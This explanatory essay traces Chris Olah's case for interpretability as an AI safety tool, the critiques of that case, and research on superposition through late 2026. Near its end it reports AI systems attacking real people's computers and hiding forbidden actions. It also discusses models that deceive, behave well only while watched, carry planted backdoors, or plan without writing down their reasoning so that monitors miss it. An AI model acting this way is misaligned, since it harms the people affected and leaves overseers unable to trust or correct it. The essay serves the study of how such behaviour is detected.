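Solving superposition would make neural networks easier to understand, but that wouldn't by itself make them safe. Olah had a fairly detailed account of how understanding might lead to safety before Anthropic existed. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2019) wrote it down in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* after a long exchange with him. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.) Hubinger warned that the post was his own interpretation. Olah replied in the comments that it was pretty accurate, but he credited anything new in it to a group of researchers around Distill and added that some of them would disagree with him about safety.

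### How understanding could help

Olah ranked auditing first among the uses of interpretability. Before releasing a network, a company would examine what it had learned and, if any of it was dangerous, discard the network and train another. Olah's team at OpenAI practised this as a game. One researcher secretly altered an image network, perhaps so that it labelled any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher had to find the alteration by studying the network's internals, without looking at the pictures it got wrong.

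Hubinger added that auditing would help with ordinary mistakes as long as the AI wasn't trying to deceive the tools. By 2023, detecting deception had become one of the main reasons Anthropic gave for doing interpretability.

Researchers could also use the tools during training, and reward a network for how it reached an answer as well as the answer itself, much as teachers ask students to show their working. Olah and his co-authors had warned in an earlier article that this would favour networks that look right when examined with the tools, including ones that make the tools give misleading results. A company that trained a model this way might then be unable to trust its own audit of the model.

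The other hopes were about machine learning as a field. Researchers mostly improve models by trying many changes and keeping whatever scores better. Olah wanted them to design models by understanding why they work. He compared the field to people who have only built bridges by piling up wood, and so don't know what to worry about in a bigger bridge. Once they have seen one proper structural analysis, they notice when a bridge hasn't had one.

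This would have required different careers, since universities and companies hired people for record scores on standard tests. Olah had helped found Distill partly so that explanatory work would count as academic publication. He also hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already knew how to study circuits they hadn't designed. Distill's suspension in 2021 removed one of the main ways to make such careers possible.

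The most speculative idea was "microscope AI", a name Olah credited to his colleague Nick Cammarata. People would train a network to predict data, then study what it had learned and act on that knowledge themselves, without letting the AI act. Olah thought such systems were unlikely to compete with AI agents, and he placed most of his hopes in the other uses of interpretability.

### The objections, and Olah's replies

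Scale was the objection that worried Olah most. In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions, several million times as many. He thought some of this gap would close by itself because many circuits are rotated or mirrored copies of each other, so researchers need to understand each pattern only once. This had made one group of curve-detecting circuits 50 times simpler. Researchers might also find larger structures, comparable to tissues in a body, and look closely only at the parts that matter for safety. If the stakes were high enough, society could pay a thousand people to do the auditing. Olah put his optimism at somewhere above 50% and called himself "probably slightly delusionally optimistic".

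He also expected models to become easier to interpret as they improve, until about human level, after which their concepts should become increasingly alien. Weak networks use muddled concepts because they lack the capacity for better ones. His evidence was that InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker image network.

Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, found this unconvincing in a review of Hubinger's post. He pointed out that even if a network uses clear concepts, people may not be able to recover them from its weights. Humans easily understand human concepts, yet neuroscientists still struggle to find them in the wiring of a brain. Olah responded to doubts of this kind by saying that critics tended to move the goalposts. He wrote that many people in 2013 thought nobody could really understand vision models, and that once researchers had made progress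 on those, critics said the hard part was language, planning or size. The sparse autoencoder results of October 2023 later weakened the objection about language, though only for small models.

A different worry was that interpretability would work and make AI more powerful. Hubinger describes Olah's answer as a bet with two possible outcomes. If designing models from understanding worked better than trial and error, AI would advance faster, but people would understand what they were building. If it didn't, interpretability would barely speed up AI progress and would still be useful for auditing. One commenter suggested a third outcome, in which researchers learn enough to build a general intelligence but not enough to make it safe.

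Olah answered that automated trial and error was so far ahead that interpretability would bring safety benefits well before it sped up AI progress. He would be more cautious if that changed. But he also said that when he asked leading machine learning researchers what would make them care about interpretability, almost all of them wanted it to help them improve their models. So the field would probably grow fastest once it could do that, which is also when it would become risky.

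In March 2023 Olah wrote a thread about a historical version of this dilemma, the 1939 argument among physicists over secrecy. Scientists had just discovered nuclear fission, and Leo Szilard wanted colleagues to withhold results about whether a chain reaction was possible. Enrico Fermi was reluctant, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published. Olah leaned towards caution. He wrote in a forum comment around that time that Anthropic treated no area of research as automatically safe to publish and weighed each release separately. Secrecy is a particular problem for safety researchers, though, because evidence that AI is dangerous can only persuade people who are allowed to see it.

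### The thread of 7 June 2023

In 2021, Olah told 80,000 Hours that he had no confident view of what the safety problem was. In a 2023 thread, he based an argument on that uncertainty. The thread builds on Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which divides the possibilities into optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. Olah drew them as a single probability distribution over how hard it is to make powerful AI safe. The difficulty ranges from trivial, through inventing the steam engine, the Apollo programme and settling P versus NP (a famous open problem in computer science), to impossible.

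Olah described safety research as "eating marginal probability", starting with the scenarios where AI safety is easiest. Suppose the difficulty of AI safety runs from 0 to 10, every value is equally likely, and existing methods work up to 2. The chance of a good outcome is then 20%. A new method that works up to 3 raises it to 30%, even though nobody knows the true difficulty.

The value of that method depends heavily on the distribution. Someone who puts 80% of the probability above 7 and spreads the rest evenly below it would value the same step from 2 to 3 at about 3 percentage points instead of 10. This explains much of the disagreement between Olah and more pessimistic researchers, who can agree on what a method does and still disagree about how much it matters.

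Each part of the distribution calls for different work:

| If safety is | Then the main task is |
|---|---|
| easy | to deal with misuse, unfairness, economic disruption and international rivalry, since existing training methods are largely enough |
| of intermediate difficulty | to invent better training methods, including ways for people to supervise AI whose work they can't fully check |
| practically unsolvable in the near term | to find this out, and to produce evidence strong enough to persuade others |

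In the thread, Olah also defended RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Some safety researchers dismissed it as product development. Although he worked on interpretability, Olah thought that RLHF and similar methods had probably done more to raise the chance of a good outcome than anything else so far. This follows from his picture if the easy end has a reasonable probability, because those methods would work there. In a pessimistic scenario, the same methods might only teach a dangerous model to behave well while people are watching.

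Because of that possibility, the worst case may look like the best. Anthropic expected that, if training methods kept improving, it would produce models that pass even very hard tests of their behaviour, including tests that deliberately tempt them to misbehave. A safe model and one only pretending to be safe would both pass, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't separate them. Anthropic wrote that telling them apart seems nearly impossible with other approaches but "merely very difficult with interpretability".

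So Olah's case for interpretability was narrower in 2023 than in 2019. It no longer depended on interpretability changing how the whole field builds models, or being the best way to make a model safe. Much of its value was in showing which world people were in. Olah had suggested something similar in 2021, when he said that even tools that caught problems only some of the time could help society judge how risky AI was, and that people coordinate better around a concrete example than an abstract danger.

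When a reader asked how likely Anthropic thought each scenario was, Olah declined to give official numbers but said its staff's views averaged out to roughly equal weight across the range. He added that a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic scenario would be terrifying, and that nobody should build a potentially catastrophic system without compelling evidence against it.

A critic in the same discussion thought that spreading probability so evenly over how hard safety might be made it too easy to justify whatever the company wanted to do. Training ever larger models is fairly harmless if safety is easy and reckless if it is nearly impossible, and a company that gives weight to both can always appeal to the convenient one. Olah doesn't really answer this in his thread. He wrote that uncertainty was no excuse for recklessness with future systems, but a distribution over difficulty doesn't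 establish how much evidence is enough to go ahead.

### Can interpretability tell the cases apart?

Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, no longer thinks that interpretability is a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. He rejected that view in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), partly in response to an essay by Amodei. The usual argument for the view is that a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear, but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. Nanda thinks that people who make this argument hold tests of behaviour to a standard that interpretability can't meet either.

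Nanda's most important reason is that proving a negative is very hard. A researcher who finds no sign of deception in a network may have missed it, and nobody knows whether understanding 90% of the network, or even 99.99%, would be enough. The tools also make errors, even when the model isn't trying to hide anything. Nanda suggested a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough definition of "highly reliable", and didn't expect human researchers to reach it with any existing approach. He was less sure what very large numbers of AI researchers might achieve.

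How badly this damages Olah's argument depends on whether the tool is meant to detect deception or to confirm safety. Suppose a model has passed every behavioural test, and people think it equally likely to be safe or deceptive. An interpretability tool flags 80% of deceptive models and 5% of safe ones. If it flags this model, the probability of deception rises from 50% to 94%. If it doesn't, the probability falls only to 17%. To lower it to 1%, the tool would have to flag about 99% of deceptive models.

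The numbers in this example are invented, but they illustrate how a mediocre tool can be good at raising an alarm and poor at giving reassurance. Nanda's argument is mainly about reassurance. In the pessimistic case, Olah needs a tool that can raise an alarm, and a much less reliable one might be enough. To be confident that the easy case holds, he would need the reliability that Nanda doubts.

The harder problem is that nobody knows the true rates. Researchers can measure them on models trained to deceive, but a model that became deceptive on its own might deceive differently, and a more capable one might hide its deception better.

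One commenter replied to Nanda that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could avoid having to prove a negative by running only that part and leaving out whatever might be hidden in the rest. Another answered that existing explanations accounted for at most 20% to 50% of the tiny parts of models they described. Nanda agreed that the idea might help if it were feasible, but warned that current methods can include things nobody has understood. He also thought that a superintelligent AI might hide something in a system that people believed they understood completely.

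A more promising reply was that researchers needn't find every deceptive mechanism. If each generation of AI helps to train the next, honest models should make their successors more honest and deceptive models should pass on their deception. People would then only need to know whether deception was high and rising or low and falling. This is close to Olah's aim of telling the scenarios apart, and it requires far less of the tools. But it assumes that the tools work equally well on each generation. If models became better at hiding their deception, measurements could show it falling when it was actually rising.

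The strongest objection to Olah's argument came from a researcher in AI control, the study of how to use an AI safely even if it is deceptive. He doubted that evidence from inside a model would convince other people it was deceptive if its behaviour gave no sign of deception. In the pessimistic case, persuading others is most of the task. A government asked to halt a profitable technology because of a pattern of activations would probably want to see the model do something wrong. Researchers might still use interpretability to choose which situations to test.

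Nanda wanted to keep interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards, since its mistakes may differ from those of behavioural tests. Anthropic took a similar position in 2023, when it called interpretability "a big, risky bet" within a wider portfolio. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda said he wanted interpretability to be used to examine real examples of worrying behaviour and determine whether people should be concerned. This more modest role is enough to support Olah's 2023 argument, but not the hope of guaranteeing that a model is safe.

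### The easy case and the persona selection model

In the June 2023 thread, Olah gave one example of an easy scenario. A language model learns from text by many people, so it might be little more than a range of possible writers. RLHF could then select a kind, thoughtful and knowledgeable one. Olah said he wouldn't bet on this, but thought it possible.

He returned to a similar idea in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), which proposes that a language model first learns to simulate many characters, or personas, by predicting text, and that further training then refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, people who use a product such as Claude are mostly dealing with that character. The paper doesn't present the idea as new. In a post on X in February 2026, Olah said he took "pretty strong versions" of the persona selection model seriously.

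Some of the evidence comes from unexpected side effects of training. When researchers train a model to write insecure code in answer to programming requests, it may also start to say that it wants to harm people. The sort of character who would slip security holes into a stranger's program might also want to harm people. If the training requests explicitly ask for insecure code, the effect goes away, because a decent character might write it when asked. Marks and colleagues also cite work on features found with sparse autoencoders. Features for sycophancy or secrecy that are active when a model reads about people with those traits also produce the traits in the Assistant when researchers strengthen them.

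If this account is complete, it is fairly good news. Developers could shape an AI's character by choosing what its training implies about it, and interpretability researchers could look for dishonesty in the Assistant using features already identified in fictional liars. But the insecure code shows that training can select a bad character by accident. A character can also mislead an investigator. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about concealing a secret goal, it continued with a plan to make paperclips, a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues think it took the goal from such stories, because nothing in its training would have rewarded that goal.

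They leave open whether the network has goals apart from the Assistant's. It may be like an operating system, running the character without any aims of its own, or it may have its own goals and play the Assistant only because that serves them. The second view is the pessimistic scenario again. In that case, the features that describe fictional liars might not reveal the deception, because it wouldn't belong to the character. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post suggested that more training could also fix the character in place until it became the model's own identity.

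Olah's post therefore leaves it unclear how hard he now thinks safety is. In 2023 he gave a similar picture as an example of an easy world, one he wouldn't bet on. By 2026 he took strong versions of it seriously, which may mean he thinks an easy world is more likely than he did before. But someone can believe that the Assistant's character explains most of what a model does and still worry about the rest of its behavior, or about which character the next round of training will select.

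## How the October 2023 forecast has held up, 2024 to 2026

Olah's forecast that superposition had become mainly an engineering problem soon gained some support. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published in May 2024, his team at Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to a full-sized Claude model instead of a one-layer transformer. The team found 13 million features with one autoencoder and also described a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge.

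Two months later, Olah wrote "The Next Five Hurdles", one of Anthropic's informal notes. He said that a year earlier he would have called superposition the most important problem in mechanistic interpretability, but he now thought there had been enough progress on it to ask what other obstacles remained. He listed five, which researchers would have to overcome before they could work on understanding the network itself. He was fairly optimistic because they could work on these five in parallel, whereas superposition had held up everything that came after it.

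### What the autoencoders missed

Another of Olah's July 2024 notes was less encouraging. Claude could answer questions about street corners and small coffee shops in San Francisco, but the autoencoder had found features only for some of the city's neighbourhoods. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such places, so the model probably had at least a hundred times as many features as the team had found. That would be more than a billion, most of them very rare in the training data and so harder to find. Olah compared the missing features to dark matter. He thought that without a major breakthrough, it might be effectively impossible to find features rarer than a certain level. Finding them is still an engineering problem in a sense, but Olah was no longer sure that anyone could solve it.

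The missing features also seemed to matter more than the usual scores suggested. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting an autoencoder into a language model's residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to, usually makes the model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. That estimate is for one autoencoder at one layer, and tracing a circuit takes several. Scores like the 79% and 94.5% in *Towards Monosemanticity* look better partly because they compare the autoencoder with removing the layer's contribution altogether, a baseline that is easy to beat. Nanda thought Bushnaq's point seemed true, but warned that converting a loss of accuracy into computing power is difficult.

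Even when the autoencoder finds a feature, its label may not describe it exactly. Anthropic's researchers had mostly checked that a concept was present when its feature was active, and had done less to check that the feature was active whenever the concept was present. A safety monitor needs both, because a feature that is active only during deception could still miss half of all deception. Three members of the team had Claude rate 160,000 snippets of text for their relevance to each of four concepts. They found some evidence that several features each cover only part of a broad topic. The Golden Gate Bridge came up too rarely to test.

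Olah also returned to the assumption behind the whole method, that features add. He conceded that the team's earlier writing had confused this with a separate claim, that every feature is a single direction. Some features, such as the time of the week, might need several dimensions if a model places midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. Most existing work could adapt to that. More computing power can't settle whether features add, however, and Olah wrote that if they don't, "it's back to the drawing board".

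### Attribution graphs and interference weights

In March 2025 Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which trace the steps behind a single response. The nodes are features active on the prompt, and the links show how much each feature contributes to later ones. If a model completes "The capital of the country where Mozart was born is" with "Vienna", the graph might run from Mozart to Austria, and then from Austria and "capital city" to Vienna. Researchers can test this by suppressing the Austria feature and seeing whether Vienna becomes less likely.

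Such a graph covers only one prompt, so it doesn't establish what the Austria feature does in other sentences. To understand the whole model, researchers would have to read the weights between features directly. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) explains why that is hard.

When features overlap, the weights between them do too. The pentagon network, which has five features in two dimensions, can be treated as a circuit that only copies each feature from input to output. Copying requires five weights, one from each feature to itself. But because the features' directions overlap, the network in effect has 25 weights: five of 1, ten of 0.31 and ten of −0.81. The last twenty are interference weights, which link every feature to every other without helping the network copy them.

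Most of this interference disappears on a single input. If only feature A is active, four of the twenty interference weights have an effect, and the bias and ReLU cancel all four. A graph for that input would correctly contain one link, from A to A. Olah and colleagues wrote that avoiding interference weights was their main reason for studying attribution graphs.

Ignoring all the small weights would not remove all the interference, because in real models some interference weights are as large as real ones. The base64 feature in *Towards Monosemanticity* is an example. A sounder test is to remove each weight in turn and see whether the network's predictions get worse. At the time, Anthropic's tools used tens of millions of features, and Olah and colleagues worried that they would eventually need billions. A billion features would have a billion billion possible weights between them, far too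 many to test one by one. Tests that need less computation, such as measuring how often a weight has any effect, looked promising in toy models.

Olah and colleagues thought that researchers could probably ignore interference weights when asking whether a model is safe, but they weren't fully convinced. One hypothesis is that these weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. They called their note very preliminary, but suggested in it that interference weights "may be the fundamental bottleneck" in analysing a whole model. So 21 months after the forecast, Olah thought that a form of superposition might be the main obstacle to his team's most ambitious goal.

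### Cammarata rereads the evidence

Nick Cammarata, who had worked with Olah at OpenAI and co-wrote *Zoom In*, raised a more basic challenge. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argued in October 2026 that the field, himself included, had misread the evidence that first persuaded it to worry about superposition.

The most important evidence was a circuit that he and Olah found in the image network InceptionV1 in 2019 and published in *Zoom In* a year later. One layer had a car feature, which seemed to spread in the next layer into a set of neurons that detected dogs. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature across the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it from the combination. This would let the network use fewer neurons, since a picture that activates that combination is probably of a car.

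The explanation requires a later neuron to read the combination, but Cammarata now reports that none does. He thinks the connections came from ordinary generalisation, with the network reusing what it had learned about one thing to recognise another. He saw no other circuit like it and knows of no other published example.

Cammarata has a similar explanation for the neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

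InceptionV1's last layer had been another reason for pessimism, because almost none of its neurons made sense. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural improvements that have since become common, without changing its size or training data, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. If lack of space forced networks to mix unrelated things, these versions should have been the most muddled.

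For language models, Cammarata's main figures come from preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B. A neuron in this kind of model can output negative as well as positive numbers, so he counts its two sides, or "poles", separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% are not yet understood. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the median neuron had scored 0 for interpretability. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

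These figures depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. He describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Somebody who sees only the finished neuron may count two jobs, while somebody who watched it develop during training would count one that grew. Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalisation and thinks it accounts for most of the apparent mixtures that remain. But a determined observer can find a connection between almost any two things after the fact, so a fairer test is whether a description of a neuron predicts what the neuron will do on new text.

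Some specialists criticized the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University said it was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Hilton's number doesn't necessarily conflict with Cammarata's, because someone could know the main function of nearly every neuron and still be unable to explain how the neurons produce one paragraph of text.

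Cammarata's employer, the startup Goodfire, also has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Olah is not known to have replied publicly to the essay.

### The tests of November 2026

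Some support for parts of Cammarata's view comes from outside Goodfire. Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found in January 2026 that a language model's own neurons describe its computations about as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder do (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*). They used this to trace circuits from neuron to neuron without first training a second network.

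Goodfire then published its own test, co-written by Cammarata, on 10 November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model, which sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those groups to zero at every step, the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one role or one that mattered far more than the rest, though a neuron for Colorado also had a rare role involving tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

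They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in several ways. In one test, a second AI model used a description to predict whether its neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is easier than picking out the passages that activate a neuron when few of them do. If a neuron were active in one passage in a hundred, and the predictions were wrong 5% of the time for both active and inactive passages, only about 16% of the passages flagged would activate the neuron.

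In a more demanding test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and then replaced its strong activations with values that an AI model had guessed from the description alone. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. A description that merely sounded plausible would be unlikely to do so well.

The finding that so few activations matter may depend partly on the choice of model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a study by a pseudonymous researcher, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary models (those without separate experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, which is still nearly three times the 7.8% in Goodfire's test.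 But the number of neurons needed for each token rose with model size, and was about twenty times as high in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. Larger models may therefore take more work to explain, even though they need a smaller share of their neurons.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic's Fellows Program studied what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what activates it. They used a tool called the J-lens to translate each neuron's contribution into words, then tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Changing a fact usually meant changing many neurons, but those neurons generally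 represented concepts related to the fact.

One of their examples is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes the word "John" more likely, both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron is polysemantic in what activates it, because the Gospels have nothing to do with passwords, but it contributes one simple thing to the output. The 1% figure is about contributions, so it doesn't refute the older observation that neurons respond to unrelated inputs, though it suggests that the observation matters less than people thought.

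Neurons also did fairly well in practical tests. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models.

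### Which claims about superposition survive

The 2026 results most weaken the claim that neurons in large language models are mostly arbitrary mixtures, and that researchers therefore have to train a second network before they can study the first. If Cammarata's new reading is right, the best-known example of superposition in a real image network wasn't superposition either, though that reading rests on his own analysis.

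Mixed neurons do not prove superposition, as the one-neuron example in *Towards Monosemanticity* had already shown. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes other ways to get mixed neurons without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two features, one along (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1). The first neuron responds to both features, so it looks polysemantic. But the directions are perpendicular and there are only as many features as neurons, so the features are not in superposition.

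This doesn't affect the toy models, which do store five features in two dimensions, or rule out superposition in the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects to find it there but not among the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would produce too much interference, and that the residual stream has a much greater need for compression. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 459,000 neurons write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector, and that many vectors can't all be perpendicular. If most of those neurons have distinct jobs, their outputs have to overlap.

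This would leave the problem of interference weights largely unsolved. A neuron in one layer influences a neuron several layers later through the residual stream, so a weight between them could reflect a real connection or only overlap in that stream. Cleaner neurons would give researchers better units to work with and save them from training an autoencoder, but researchers would still need to find out which connections matter.

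### Two teams change their aims

During this argument, two of the best-known interpretability teams stopped putting complete understanding first. In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering over the previous year. It would instead choose problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well and suit the team's particular skills. The team had already published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks.

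Anthropic's team made a similar announcement on 3 December 2026. Lindsey wrote that the team had historically focused mainly on the long-term goal of understanding networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason was that reading what a model writes may be becoming a less reliable way to catch problems. Companies watch for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model can plan silently, people have to look at its activations to see the plan. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global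 Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced one tool for this, the J-lens, as a way to identify concepts that a model is ready to put into words, including ones that never appear in its output.

Lindsey's other main reason was the growing number of real incidents. Claude and other systems had attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators wanted to know what a model was "thinking" at the time, and the interpretability team had put a lot of work into answering that question.

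These reasons are mostly about urgency, and a team could accept all of them and still believe that superposition was nearly solved. But the change suggests that Anthropic no longer expected to have a full account of its models soon enough to use it as the main tool for present safety problems. Basic research remains on the team's list, though Lindsey describes it as the study of how models think and generalise, at several levels of abstraction.
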